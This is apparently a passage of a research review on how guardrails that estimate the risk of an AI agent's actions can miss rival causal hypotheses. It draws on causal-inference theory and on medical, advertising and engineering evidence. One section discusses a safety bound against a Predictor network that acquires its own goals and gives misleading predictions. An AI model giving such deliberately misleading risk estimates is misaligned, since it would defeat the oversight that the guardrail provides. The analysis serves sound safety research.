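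Designers cannot choose α by checking the theorem's condition, because it depends on the prior of the true hypothesis and they don't know which hypothesis is true. They could make α extremely small to be safe, but the set would also admit many false hypotheses that predict harm from harmless actions. Bengio and colleagues note that some simple theories of this kind may remain consistent with any amount of data. They suggest that demonstrations of safe behaviour by a mentor might keep the guardrail from blocking too much.

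The credible set also depends on how finely the class divides its hypotheses. Suppose B has a posterior of 50%, and the other 50% is split evenly among 1,000 versions of A with slightly different coefficients, which all put the risk of setting X to 3 at about 75%. Each version has a posterior of 0.05%, so with α at 1%, none of them is in the set. The supposedly cautious estimate is then 2.3%, while the plain average is 39%. The theorem still holds, since it requires α to be below the prior of the true version. But a designer who thinks of A as a single hypothesis with a prior of 50% could easily choose an α that is far too large.

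### When the sampler misses it

Even if the true hypothesis is in the class and has enough weight, the guardrail can miss it because it works from a sample. If a rival has 1% of the posterior, the chance that 100 independent draws all miss it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The chance falls to about 5% after 300 draws and about 1 in 23,000 after 1,000. The number of draws needed for a 95% chance of drawing a rival at least once is about 3 divided by its share of the posterior.

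This arithmetic assumes that the sampler draws the rival in proportion to its posterior probability. If the sampler draws it only 0.01% of the time, 100 draws miss it 99% of the time. If the sampler gives it zero probability, no number of draws will find it. The draws alone cannot show which case applies.

In the two-variable example, missing a rival with 1% of the weight lowers the average only from 3.0% to 2.3%, but it lowers the estimate from the credible set from 75% to 2.3%. The cautious rule therefore depends most on the hypotheses that a sampler is most likely to miss, and Bengio and colleagues say that approximating the credible set is much harder than approximating the posterior. They suggest searching directly for plausible hypotheses that predict harm, which a later section covers.

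*Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks* tests how well DAG-GFlowNet, the graph-building network described earlier, covers tied hypotheses, using 853 observations of 11 signalling proteins in T cells. Graphs in the same Markov equivalence class tie on score, so a good sampler should draw many different members of a large class. The researchers counted the distinct graphs that each method drew from each class.

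DAG-GFlowNet drew several equivalent graphs from some classes, as did two methods based on Markov chain Monte Carlo, which explore possible graphs by changing one or a few edges at a time. Two methods based on variational inference did much worse. In 1,000 draws, BCD Nets produced only two distinct graphs, from different classes. DiBS covered many classes, some with very low scores, but drew only one graph from each.

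The collapse did not show up in a common measure of accuracy, the number of edges that must be added, removed or reversed to turn a sampled graph into a reference graph from the biological literature. BCD Nets scored best of the seven methods, with an average of 18.1 changes against 22.9 for DAG-GFlowNet, partly because its graphs had few edges, about four on average. Anyone choosing a sampler by this score alone would have picked the one that had lost almost all the rival graphs.

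The count of distinct graphs is more relevant to a guardrail, but it does not measure what share of each class the sampler covered. A more direct test compares the sampler with the exact posterior, which is feasible for up to five variables, which allow 29,281 graphs. In 20 such problems, DAG-GFlowNet's probabilities for individual edges correlated strongly with the exact ones. Training became harder as the dataset grew, because a single edge could then change a graph's score drastically. More data can therefore make the rivals harder to find, even though the data are not evidence against them.

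GFlowNets can also miss hypotheses that are as good as those they find. Malek, Sharma and Lahlou (2025), in *Loss-Guided Auxiliary Agents for Overcoming Mode Collapse in GFlowNets*, trained one on a chain of 100 states. It started at one end and could stop at any state or move on to the next. Both ends had a reward of 101 and every other state had a reward of 1, so a correct sampler would choose each end about a third of the time. With ordinary training, the network quickly learned to stop at the near end but typically took about 190,000 attempts to discover the far one.

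They then added a second network that looks for cases where the first still has a high training error. When the task was to generate balanced sequences of 40 brackets, ordinary training found 89 distinct valid sequences in 16,000 draws, and the new method found 7,746. With 24 brackets, however, ordinary training found about twice as many as the new method. Malek and colleagues also tried both methods on causal graphs, but they scored closeness to the true graph and did not count equivalent graphs. Their results show that better exploration can recover many missing hypotheses, but not how many rivals a guardrail would still lack.

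### Safety relative to the posterior

LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded, is developing a guardrail based on these ideas. Its central component is the Predictor, a neural network trained to approximate the posterior over statements about the world. The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues sets out the guardrail's safety argument and addresses the worry that such a network could acquire its own goals and give misleading predictions to further them.

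The paper defines a Predictor as dangerous if deploying it behind its guardrail raises the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set limit, compared with giving no predictions. Its main theorem gives an upper bound on the probability of training a dangerous Predictor. The bound is the largest share of dangerous networks among untrained networks with about the same error, multiplied by the largest factor by which training can increase that share.

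Bengio and colleagues argue that both should be small. The harms they consider would require the Predictor to underestimate risk many times in a coordinated way, and training never rewards it for the consequences of its answers. Their example is a mental-health chatbot that could cause severe harm only if the guardrail wrongly approved 100 messages to each of 100 users. If one network in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The theorem does not assume independence, and they give the figure only to convey the scale.

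The definition of danger uses the posterior probability of harm. If A is true but has only 1% of the posterior, a perfectly trained Predictor estimates the risk of setting X to 3 at 3.0%. In log-odds, that is about 0.28 higher than the 2.3% risk of leaving X alone, but the true increase is about 4.8. A Predictor that approves this action therefore counts as dangerous only if the limit is below 0.28.

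A missing rival can also produce the coordinated errors that the argument treats as rare. A posterior that lacks A underestimates the risk of every large setting of X, for every user, on every occasion. A Predictor that matches this posterior makes the same errors, but the theorem does not count them because they are not deviations from the Predictor's training target.

The paper also requires that a guardrail using the exact posterior would keep the total risk of a whole deployment within the limit. It says developers must check or assume this for each deployment, because many individually acceptable predictions could add up to a serious risk. But the condition uses the same posterior to measure risk, so with A missing, setting X to 3 would add nothing to the calculated total.

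Bengio and colleagues say their theorems do not settle whether the data contain enough information for the posterior to assess the relevant hazards correctly. Their paper covers misalignment that arises within the Predictor, not harm from honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. They regard the posterior as an honest standard even when it is wrong, because it depends only on the prior, the data and the class of models, and not on any preference about the outcome.

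The choice also makes the mathematics more tractable, because the true probability distribution is unknown, but the prior and the data fully determine the posterior. If the posterior also defines what counts as safe in deployment, the usual problem of whether a network will generalise to new conditions becomes an optimisation problem. More computing power can then help the Predictor approximate the posterior more closely, but it cannot correct any difference between the posterior and the true distribution.

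When the data leave a harmful mechanism uncertain, the authors expect the posterior to reflect that uncertainty and the guardrail to account for it. This works if the rival has substantial weight. When A and B are equally probable, the log-odds of harm rise by 3.3, which should exceed any sensible margin. When the rival has a probability of 1%, they rise by only 0.28, because this guardrail averages over the posterior instead of taking the highest risk in a credible set.

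The Predictor can also improve its estimates by averaging over a small set of possible explanations that another trained component proposes, so a rival can be missing from that set too. One design rule reduces this danger by requiring the component to consider whether a claim is true when it explains a record of someone making that claim. If a scientist has written that X causes Y, that possibility therefore enters the calculation at least when the Predictor tries to explain the statement. The rule does not help with an explanation that nobody has put forward. A later section discusses whether to reserve some probability for such explanations.

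## How common are such rivals in theory?

Unless a system makes assumptions about how its data arise, its hypothesis always has a rival that fits the passive data exactly as well but predicts a different result for some action. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2022) proved this as part of the causal hierarchy theorem in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*. The theorem does not establish for how many actions the two hypotheses' predictions differ, or whether they differ about harm.

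### The causal hierarchy theorem

The computer scientist Judea Pearl divides questions about causes into three levels. Level 1 is about seeing, such as how many of the patients who took a drug survived. Level 2 is about doing, such as how many would survive if every patient got the drug. Level 3 is about imagining, such as whether a patient who died without the drug would have lived with it. A full causal model determines the answers at all three levels. A level collapses to the one below if the answers at the lower level determine all the answers at the higher one.

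A drug can be associated with higher survival in past records even though giving it to everyone would lower survival. In an example from Bareinboim and colleagues, 74% of treated patients survive, compared with 32% of untreated ones, but 25% would survive if everyone got the drug and 40% if nobody did. Doctors mostly prescribe the drug for high blood pressure, which in this example occurs only in people with a natural resistance to the disease. The drug helps resistant patients and harms the others. A rival hypothesis, that the drug accounts for the whole difference in survival, fits the records of treatment and survival equally well but predicts 74% survival if everyone gets it.

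Every causal model has a rival that gives the same passive data (level 1) but a different result for at least one intervention (level 2). The theorem is usually summarized as saying that the levels almost never collapse, because a causal model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero chance of a collapse. The exceptions are some simple deterministic models, and they occur only between levels 2 and 3. A guardrail has to get from level 1 to level 2, where there are no exceptions.

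If any of the variables depend on each other, the proof constructs a rival in which they all depend on a single hidden cause and not on one another. This rival reproduces the passive data, but in it, setting one variable has no effect on the rest. It is a general form of the third account of X and Y in the first section.

If the variables are all independent, the rival contains an effect that never shows up in the records. Suppose half of patients are treated, half recover, and the two are uncorrelated. The obvious hypothesis is that the treatment does nothing. The rival hypothesis is that two hidden fair coins are tossed for each patient. Patients are treated if the coins match. They recover if the first coin is heads, or if they are treated and the second coin is heads. The treatment can therefore make a difference only when the first coin is tails and the second is heads, but those patients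 are never treated because their coins don't match. The records look the same under both hypotheses, yet under the rival, treating everyone would raise the recovery rate from 50% to 75%. If the outcome were an injury instead of a recovery, a system could find no correlation in any amount of data and still approve an action that raised the risk from 50% to 75%.

### Can the data verify the missing assumptions?

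A statement about probability zero depends on how one measures the space of models. Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, proved a version of the theorem based on what data could confirm. They call a hypothesis verifiable if there is a series of tests whose chance of accepting it approaches 1 as the data grow if it is true, and stays below a fixed limit if it is false. They show that no assumption strong enough to derive all counterfactuals from experiments is verifiable, even for a researcher who can run every conceivable experiment.

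This result also concerns the step from level 2 to level 3, so it does not directly cover a guardrail that learns from passive data. For the lower step, Ibeling and Icard prove only that level 2 never collapses to level 1 without assumptions. That still implies a similar limit on verification. If an assumption is strong enough to settle the effect of every action from passive data, those data can sometimes refute it but can never verify it. Any model that satisfies the assumption has a rival with the same passive data and different effects. The assumption has to exclude that rival, and no test on passive data can show whether excluding it was right.

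*The Causal Description Gap* (Emadi, 2026) measures how much causal structure passive data can leave undetermined. For example, ten binary variables might always agree, with all zeros and all ones equally likely. These data could come from a tree in which the root variable is random and every other variable copies its parent. There are 10⁹ such trees, and they all produce the same data. Setting a variable to 0 forces everything downstream of it to 0, so each tree implies different results for interventions.

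In a second family of models, the variables form two layers, and each possible link between the layers is either present or absent. If someone sets a variable in the first layer to 0, the probability that a given variable in the second layer becomes 0 is 1 if the two are linked and one half if they aren't. When each link is as likely to exist as not, any method that learns from passive data will misestimate this probability by at least 0.25 on average, however large the sample. These are extreme cases, since the log contains only two distinct readings, but they show that the number of rivals can grow very quickly with the size of the system.

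### Counting equivalent causal graphs

The rivals in the proof of the hierarchy theorem rely on hidden causes. If there are none, and no feedback loops either, a narrower question is how many causal graphs share a Markov equivalence class. Two graphs do so if they link the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders, which are places where two variables with no link between them both point to a third. Gillispie and Perlman (2001), in *Enumerating Markov Equivalence Classes of Acyclic Digraph Models*, used a computer to count the classes for up to ten variables:

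| Variables | Equivalence classes | Ratio of classes to graphs | Share of classes with one member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.667 | 50% |
| 3 | 11 | 0.440 | 36% |
| 5 | 8,782 | 0.300 | 30% |
| 10 | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ | 0.268 | 28% |

The ratio appears to level off at about 0.267, or about 3.7 graphs per class on average. Schmid and Sly (2022) later proved in *On the Number and Size of Markov Equivalence Classes* that the ratio does approach a positive constant, and that the expected size of a randomly chosen graph's class stays bounded as the number of variables grows.

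More than a quarter of classes have a single member, which is the most common size, but only about 7% of causal graphs are alone in their class because larger classes contain more graphs. With three variables, for example, 25 graphs fall into 11 classes, an average of 2.3 per class. But six of those graphs share one class, and a graph picked at random belongs to a class with 3.2 members on average.

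These averages also give every graph the same weight, and most possible graphs are dense. With ten variables, the median class has about 25 links out of a possible 45. Dense graphs have few equivalents because an arrow can be reversed without changing the class only if the variables at its two ends have the same other causes. This is rare when each variable has many causes.

Real causal systems are probably sparser, and sparse graphs can have many equivalents. In a sparse graph, many arrows run from a variable with no causes to a variable with no other cause, as in the two-variable example. If such arrows don't share any variables, each can be reversed separately, so 20 of them already give 2²⁰, or about a million, equivalent graphs. *Lower Bounds on the Size of Markov Equivalence Classes* (Jahn, Eberhardt and Schulman, 2025) proves that if the average number of links per variable stays fixed,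 the number of equivalent graphs grows almost exponentially with the number of variables.

Their bound describes growth and is very loose for graphs of ordinary size. With the constants in the proof, it guarantees at least one reversible arrow only for graphs with more than two million variables. The 20 pairs are a better guide to why classes can be large in practice.

Jahn and colleagues also drop the other two assumptions. For random graphs that allow feedback loops, the expected class size is at least exponential in the number of variables. For graphs that allow hidden common causes, it is at least exponential in the square of that number, and equivalent graphs can even differ in which variables are directly linked. The average of 3.7 therefore holds only if there are no hidden causes or loops and dense graphs are as likely as sparse ones, and a guardrail can rarely assume any of these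 conditions.

### Two theories under one policy rule

Economists encountered the same problem in the 1970s. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976), Robert Lucas argued that economic models estimated from past data are a poor guide to the effects of new policies. People act on what they expect the government to do, so a change in policy changes their behaviour, and with it the relationships in the data. Thomas Sargent's *The Observational Equivalence of Natural and Unnatural Theories of Macroeconomics* (1976) showed that two opposing theories could fit the data equally well as long as the authorities kept to one policy rule.

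Here is a simple version. Let y be how far output is above or below normal, and m the growth of the money supply. The central bank follows the rule m = −0.4 × (last period's y) + a random surprise, so it expands the money supply when output is low. Consider two theories:

- Only unexpected money matters: y = 0.8 × (last period's y) + 0.5 × (m − expected m) + noise.
- All money matters: y = 1.0 × (last period's y) + 0.5 × m + noise.

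People who know the rule expect m to be −0.4 times last period's y. Substituting this into the first equation gives the second, because the coefficient on last period's y becomes 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.0. No amount of data collected under this rule can distinguish the theories.

Now suppose the bank responds twice as strongly, with −0.8 in place of −0.4. If only unexpected money matters, output behaves just as before, because people expect the stronger response. If all money matters, the share of a slump that carries over to the next period falls from 0.8 to 0.6, and the standard deviation of output falls by a quarter. Yet under either theory, a one-off surprise of one extra unit of money raises output by 0.5 while the old rule is in place. So even a log of thousands of deliberate actions may not show what would happen under a new rule, if all of those actions followed the old one.

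### What assumptions can recover

The theorems assume almost nothing about how the data arise, and few analysts start from so little. Bareinboim and colleagues themselves warn against reading their theorem as a general impossibility result. In the drug example, it is enough to record blood pressure and to know that, apart from chance, it is the only thing doctors consider. All treated patients with high blood pressure survive, as do 1.6% of the treated patients without it. About 24% of all patients have high blood pressure, so treating everyone would lead to a survival rate of

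0.2375 × 100% + 0.7625 × 1.6% ≈ 25%,

which is correct. The do-calculus is a set of rules for deriving such formulas from a known causal graph. Shpitser and Pearl (2008), in *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy*, give methods that find a formula whenever the graph allows one. Emadi notes that if the graph is known, the noise terms are independent and every combination of values has a positive probability, passive data settle the result of every intervention.

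The graph itself can sometimes be learned from passive data too. A and B fit the data equally well because all the variables and noise in the example are Gaussian. If A were true but X and the noise in Y were uniform, with the same variances as before, X would lie between −1.73 and 1.73, and the noise between −1.04 and 1.04. X could then be anywhere from −1.30 to 1.30 when Y is 0, but only between 1.70 and 1.73 when Y is 2.4. This would rule out B, under which X equals 0.8Y plus noise whose spread is the same for every Y. Ibeling and Icard cite the general result that passive data are enough to identify any model in which all relationships are linear, the noise is not Gaussian and there are no hidden causes.

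Gaussian models can also become identifiable, for instance if all the noise terms are assumed to have the same variance. An effect must then vary more than its cause. In the two-variable log, X and Y are correlated but have the same variance, which contradicts the assumption. If Y's variance had been larger by the right amount, the log would have fit the assumption and, under that assumption, supported A, but it would not have shown that the assumption was true.

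In some systems, the levels of the hierarchy even coincide. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) finds that, because of the unusual structure of language models, all three levels give the same probabilities when one conditions only on the root variable, which has no causes inside the causal model.

Most of these methods require ruling out hidden causes, or at least knowing which variables they affect. A single hidden cause behind all the variables can reproduce any passive data, including the uniform log above. Even a graph that shows which variables share a hidden cause may not be enough. Emadi constructs models from pairs of variables, with a hidden cause shared within each pair. Each added pair doubles the number of possible answers about interventions that are consistent with the same graph and passive data.

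### Rivals that agree about the action

Having many rivals need not mean much uncertainty about a particular action. Maathuis, Kalisch and Bühlmann (2009), in *Estimating high-dimensional intervention effects from observational data*, developed a way to list the possible effects of an action across an equivalence class. They wanted to know which genes affect vitamin B₂ production in a bacterium but had only observational data.

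In linear Gaussian models, the effect on Y of setting X under a given graph is zero if Y is a direct cause of X. Otherwise, it is the coefficient on X in a regression of Y on X and X's direct causes. The method therefore needs only the possible sets of direct causes of X, not every graph in full. For the two-variable log, the possible effects are 0.8 (under A) and 0 (under B).

Sometimes all the values on the list are the same, or at least have the same sign. Suppose the log also records V and W, which are unrelated to each other and both affect X. They also correlate with Y under A, but not under B. If they correlate with Y in the log and there are no hidden causes, only graphs with an arrow from X to Y remain, and 0.8 is the only value on the list.

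A raw count of equivalent graphs can be misleading. The 20 separate pairs allow about a million of them, but if the proposed action sets X in one pair and only Y in that pair matters, the other 19 arrows are irrelevant. Half of the graphs give an effect of 0.8 and half give 0. Even a class of only two graphs can give different effects for the one action that matters.

*Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Counting and Sampling Markov Equivalent DAGs with Applications* (2022) notes that, in general, an effect can differ between members of a class, although for some classes it can be computed directly. Lists of possible effects can also exaggerate disagreement. In simulations for *Minimal enumeration of all possible total effects in a Markov equivalence class* (2020), a local version of the method often returned more distinct values than there were possible effects, especially when there were few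 possible effects.

Maathuis and colleagues rank genes by the smallest absolute value on the list, because a gene that has a large effect under every graph is a good candidate for an experiment. A guardrail should use the largest absolute value instead. In the two-variable example, the smallest effect is 0, which makes any setting of X look safe, while the largest, 0.8, reveals the danger. The list also leaves out rivals with hidden causes, so the result could be different even if all the values on the list agree.

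### Three different rates

The question of how common rivals are has three parts: how often a rival exists, how often it predicts a different result for the proposed action, and how often that difference changes the verdict on harm. The hierarchy theorem gives the first rate for systems that make no assumptions, and the graph counts give it for some that do, but neither gives the other two rates.

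Khanzadeh and colleagues define interventional risk as the share of allowed interventions, all weighted equally, for which two models give different answers. They also define the separation cost as the smallest departure from the observed state at which the models disagree. If every allowed intervention departs from the observed state by less than this, the risk is zero and the rival model has no practical importance.

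The two-variable example shows how far apart the rates can be. A and B always tie on the data, and they predict different distributions of Y for every setting of X. But with a 5% limit on risk, they lead to different decisions only when X is above about 1.27. How often this happens depends on what the agent proposes:

| Settings the agent proposes | A rival exists | Predictions for Y differ | Decisions differ |
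|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed like past readings of X | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 3 | 100% | 100% | 58% |
| Always 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

An agent that does better with larger values of X will tend to propose the settings in the bottom row. If an agent is searching for unusual actions, the rival hypotheses may therefore often disagree about its proposals, even if they rarely disagree about ordinary actions.

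Even when the decisions differ, a missing rival leads to harm only if it is true and predicts more harm than the hypothesis the guardrail uses. In the 1950s the statistician Ronald Fisher pointed out that a gene might cause both smoking and lung cancer. *Causal KL* (O'Donnell, Korb and Allison, 2021) uses this example to illustrate observational equivalence, since data on smoking and cancer alone can't distinguish Fisher's hypothesis from smoking causing cancer. A guardrail using only the gene hypothesis would have allowed people to take up smoking, while one using only the correct hypothesis, that smoking causes cancer, would have blocked it despite also lacking a rival.

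The same is true of the rivals that the hierarchy theorem guarantees. When the variables depend on each other, the rival in its proof is a hidden common cause, under which setting X leaves the risk at its usual level. A guardrail that uses only A and misses this rival will at worst block some safe actions. The theorem does not guarantee a more alarming rival for every hypothesis and every action, so it can't show how often missing one would lead to harm. That rate depends on the system and on the actions people or agents choose. Estimating it requires records of what happened when they acted on models that had fitted past observations well.

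## How often do well-fitting models fail on new actions in practice?

In medicine, estimates from passive records differ from those of randomised trials by more than chance would explain in about one comparison in six. A randomised trial assigns treatments at random, so it sets them from outside, like do(X = 3) in the two-variable example. Medicine has the most data because doctors often use a treatment for years before anyone runs a trial. Advertising, biology, engineering and machine learning offer fewer comparisons, and researchers in those fields count different things.

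### The heart-rhythm drugs

About a fifth of people who survive a heart attack have irregular rhythms (arrhythmias) in the heart's lower chambers in the following weeks, often extra beats. Bigger (1987), in *Methodology for clinical trials with antiarrhythmic drugs to prevent cardiac death*, reported that these arrhythmias raise the risk of dying two- to fourfold and predict death independently of how well the heart pumps. The natural explanation was that an extra beat can set off a fatal rhythm. If so, a drug that suppresses extra beats should save lives. Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed them well. By April 1989, more than 200,000 Americans were taking one or the other, according to manufacturers' estimates cited in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989).

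The records also fitted a rival hypothesis that a damaged heart might cause both the extra beats and the deaths, in which case suppressing the beats would not prevent the deaths. Bigger described a similar ambiguity in patients with more dangerous arrhythmias. Those who responded to drugs lived longer, either because the drugs worked or because the tests sorted patients into low-risk and high-risk groups. Neither explanation included the possibility that the drugs were killing some patients.

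In earlier trials, some anti-arrhythmic drugs, such as beta blockers, had reduced deaths, but according to an official summary, *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, it was unclear whether suppressing arrhythmias was the reason. To find out, CAST's investigators tried encainide, flecainide and moricizine on 2,309 patients who had extra heartbeats but few or no symptoms. In 1,727 of them (75%), a portable heart monitor showed that one of the drugs suppressed the extra beats. These patients were then randomly assigned to receive either that drug or a placebo.

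*Preliminary report* (1989) found that after an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo. The investigators stopped that part of the trial. Journal Watch gave the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo, or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated.

Ordinary records could easily have hidden the drugs' harm. Wyse, Hallstrom and colleagues (1991), in *Events in the cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial (CAST)*, studied 318 patients whom the investigators never randomised, mostly because the drugs had failed to suppress their extra beats or had caused side effects. Of these, 8.5% died or were revived after a cardiac arrest, compared with 4% of the placebo group. When Wyse and colleagues compared patients with similar medical histories, they found no significant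 difference. The patients who had responded to the drugs were healthier to begin with.

Among patients taking encainide or flecainide, 8.3% died, compared with 8.5% of those left out of the randomised comparison. The figures are not quite comparable, because the second group includes people who had survived a cardiac arrest. But a doctor comparing patients who responded and stayed on the drugs with those who did not would have seen little difference, even though the drugs more than doubled the death rate.

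CAST is only partly a case of an unrepresented rival, because the action was familiar and the harmful hypothesis was already known. Doctors had prescribed these drugs many times, and the trial's new element was choosing at random who took them. Maloney notes that the drugs' official labels included a warning that they could worsen the heart's rhythm, but that advertisements in medical journals played this down. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias* contrasts the usual lesson, that doctors should trust trials over reasoning about mechanisms, with Holman's, that the manufacturers' financial interests distorted the evidence. On Holman's account, people knew of the harmful hypothesis but gave it too little weight.

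The investigators knew that the other two drugs were dangerous, but they still did not know whether the third, moricizine, was safe. It had shown no significant excess of deaths by 1989, so they continued with it in a second trial. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 on placebo or no treatment, and that trial also ended early.

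### Trials that overturned established practice

CAST is a famous case, so it is weak evidence of how often such failures happen. In *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals reveals 396 medical reversals*, Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019) looked for all similar cases in three leading journals. They defined a medical reversal as a practice that does no better in a randomised trial than an earlier or lesser standard of care. They read 3,017 reports of randomised trials, identified 415 possible reversals, and dropped 19 that systematic reviews contradicted, leaving 396.

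The reversal rate depends heavily on which trials are counted. The 396 reversals are 13% of all the trials, but 1,373 of those trials tested new practices, which by definition could not be reversed. Of the 1,644 trials that tested established practices, 24% were reversals. A similar count in cancer medicine, *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis of high-impact oncology journals*, found 64 reversals, which is 4% of all 1,542 trials but 13% of the 495 that tested established practices.

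A reversal can mean only that a treatment was useless, so most of these figures are not rates of harm. Some practices did harm patients, though. In one trial of stroke patients, compression stockings did not reduce blood clots in the legs (10% had clots with the stockings and 10.5% without), and 5% of those wearing them had adverse events, compared with 1% of the others. In another trial, people on a weight-loss programme lost 3.5 kg with a wearable activity tracker and 5.9 kg without one.

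Some of the overturned practices had rested on a plausible mechanism, expert opinion or a small earlier trial rather than on a model that fitted past data well. Herrera-Perez and colleagues did not sort the reversals by the quality of the supporting evidence. Researchers also tend to run trials of practices they already doubt. The 24% is therefore a poor estimate of how often an ordinary established practice would fail if tested.

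### Observational estimates against randomised ones

A more direct approach is to compare the answers that passive records and trials give to the same medical question. In 2024, the medical-evidence organisation Cochrane pooled many such comparisons in *How similar are estimates of treatment effectiveness derived from randomised controlled trials and observational studies?*, covering 47 reviews, 34 of which contributed to the main analysis. The two kinds of estimate differed by about 8% on average, or 12% for drugs alone. In 23 of the 34 reviews, they agreed on average. Cochrane rates the certainty of this evidence as low.

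Such an average is a poor guide to any single decision, because errors in opposite directions cancel. If records make one drug look twice as good as it is and another half as good, the average error is zero. Salcher-Konrad, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Treatment Effects in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies of Pharmacological Interventions*, therefore counted disagreements one question at a time. They took 346 questions about drugs for which earlier researchers had combined both randomised and non-randomised studies, and compared the odds ratios from the two kinds of study. (An odds ratio here is the odds of a bad outcome with the drug divided by the odds without it, so a value below 1 favours the drug.) They also reported results for the 146 questions on which the first non-randomised study appeared before the first trial.

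| Type of disagreement | All 346 questions | Non-randomised study first (146) |
|---|---|---|
| Odds ratios differ at least twofold | 35.0% | 36.3% |
| Difference is larger than chance would explain | 15.6% | 21.2% |
| Only one kind of study finds a clear effect, or the two find opposite effects | 37.6% | 34.2% |

On average, the two kinds of study agreed closely, as they did in the Cochrane review. The right-hand column is closer to a guardrail's situation, because someone could have used the non-randomised study to predict the trial's result.

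The rows count different things. Small studies often produce odds ratios that differ twofold by chance, and the typical question had only three trials and two non-randomised studies. The last row includes many cases in which one kind of study was too small to give a clear answer. Only four questions (1.2%) had one kind of study clearly finding benefit and the other clearly finding harm. The middle row is the best guide to real disagreement, although the test would flag about 5% of questions even if no real differences existed, and would miss many real differences where the studies were small.

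Salcher-Konrad and colleagues also estimated how much the disagreement varies between questions after allowing for chance. The average ratio is 0.95, with a standard deviation of 0.26 on the logarithmic scale. If these differences follow a bell curve, the non-randomised odds ratio will be between 0.57 and 1.58 times the randomised one for 95% of drug questions. A drug with no effect could therefore appear to cut the odds of a bad outcome by more than 40%. Nutrition research gives almost the same range. *Evaluating agreement between individual nutrition randomised controlled trials and cohort studies* (2025) compared 54 trials with 54 similar studies that followed people's health over time. The average ratio was 1, but the predicted range for a new pair was 0.64 to 1.56, and nine of the pairs (17%) clearly differed.

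Even observational studies designed to imitate randomised trials often reach different conclusions from them. Salcher-Konrad and colleagues cite a project that used health-care databases to imitate 32 randomised trials as closely as possible. The researchers had chosen trials for which good data were available, but the database studies reached the same conclusion as the trials in only 56% of cases.

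Records can mislead even when they come from deliberate actions. In some non-randomised studies, doctors give the treatment as an experiment but choose who gets it. These studies exaggerated the benefit of drugs by 19% on average, whereas purely observational studies showed no consistent exaggeration. An AI agent's log of its own past actions has the same weakness if the agent chose each action because the circumstances looked favourable.

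### Advertisements and genes

Medical records and trials often cover different patients, doses or outcomes, so hidden causes may not explain a disagreement between them. Online advertising avoids most of this problem because a platform can run an experiment and collect passive records on the same people. In *Close Enough?* (2023), Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer analysed 663 Facebook experiments, each of which withheld a campaign's advertisements from a random group of users. The researchers then tried to estimate the effects without that group by comparing users who saw the advertisements with similar users who did not. They had more than 5,000 recorded characteristics available for this comparison.

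For purchases and similar outcomes, the median effect in the experiments was an increase of 5%. The median estimate was 24% with the better of the two methods and 64% with the other. The likely explanation is that Facebook shows advertisements to people who are already inclined to respond, and even a huge dataset with 5,000 characteristics leaves out important causes of that choice. An earlier comparison of 15 Facebook experiments by Gordon and other colleagues reached a similar conclusion. These results show how large the errors are but not how often they lead to bad decisions, since an advertiser may decide correctly even with a badly exaggerated estimate.

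Biologists have tested models on something closer to an untried action. In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (2025), Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders used data from cells in which other researchers had increased the activity of 100 genes one at a time and of 124 pairs of genes together. They trained seven deep-learning models on the single genes and half of the pairs, then tested how well the models predicted the cells' responses to the other 62 pairs. Simply adding together the separate effects of the two genes gave more accurate predictions than any of the models.

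The result is discouraging for the models but less so for predicting new actions in general. The simple rule predicted new combinations fairly well because the effects of most pairs were close to the sum of the two genes' separate effects. However, it cannot predict interactions between genes, which are the cases where two actions that are safe separately might be dangerous together. The models' errors may have come from having too few examples rather than from lacking a rival hypothesis, since they had learned from interventions and the direction of causation was not in doubt.

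### A material in a new climate

An engineering simulation comes closest to the problem a guardrail faces, because its author knew the truth and could see which mistake each model made. *Physics-constrained differentiable causal discovery of constitutive mechanisms through boundary value problems* (Kraus, 2026) simulates a plastic-like plate with a hole in it. Heat and moisture both weaken the plate, but in different ways. Outdoors, warm air is usually dry, so Kraus gave the simulated field data a correlation of −0.998 between temperature and moisture. A second dataset imitated a climate chamber, where an engineer can set the two independently.

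Kraus fitted five models to each set, with a realistic amount of measurement noise, and asked them to predict the force in the plate as a machine stretched it:

| Climate | Models from field data | Models from chamber data |
|---|---|---|
| Hot and dry (familiar from the field data) | 3.6% average error | 1.3% |
| Hot and humid (absent from the field data) | 16.9% (range 9.0% to 41.5%) | 2.0% |

All five field models failed in the new climate, where even the best had more than twice the error that the worst had in the familiar climate. They had learned the combined effect of heat and moisture accurately but had divided it wrongly between the two. Kraus notes that an engineer who tested the models in a familiar climate would have accepted them.

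Even in the familiar climate, where the field models predicted the force well, they also overestimated the damage inside the plate by 49% to 66%. In the hot and humid climate, the worst model underestimated the damage by a factor of 2.4, while another overestimated it by a factor of about 1.8. Nobody can measure this damage directly in the tests Kraus simulated, so checking the models' fit could not have revealed these errors. A safety limit based on the damage estimates would have been too strict in the familiar climate and, with the worst model, far too lax in the hot and humid one.

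The true explanation was among the candidates in every case. Because the correlation was not quite perfect, the field data were enough to identify it when measurements were perfectly precise. But the rivals were nearly tied, as in the earlier calculations with a small d, so measurement noise was enough to obscure the true one. The fitting method kept only the best-fitting model, which amounts to losing a rival in the sampler. Allowing all 13 possible effects to stay in the model still left an average error of 13.9% in the new climate.

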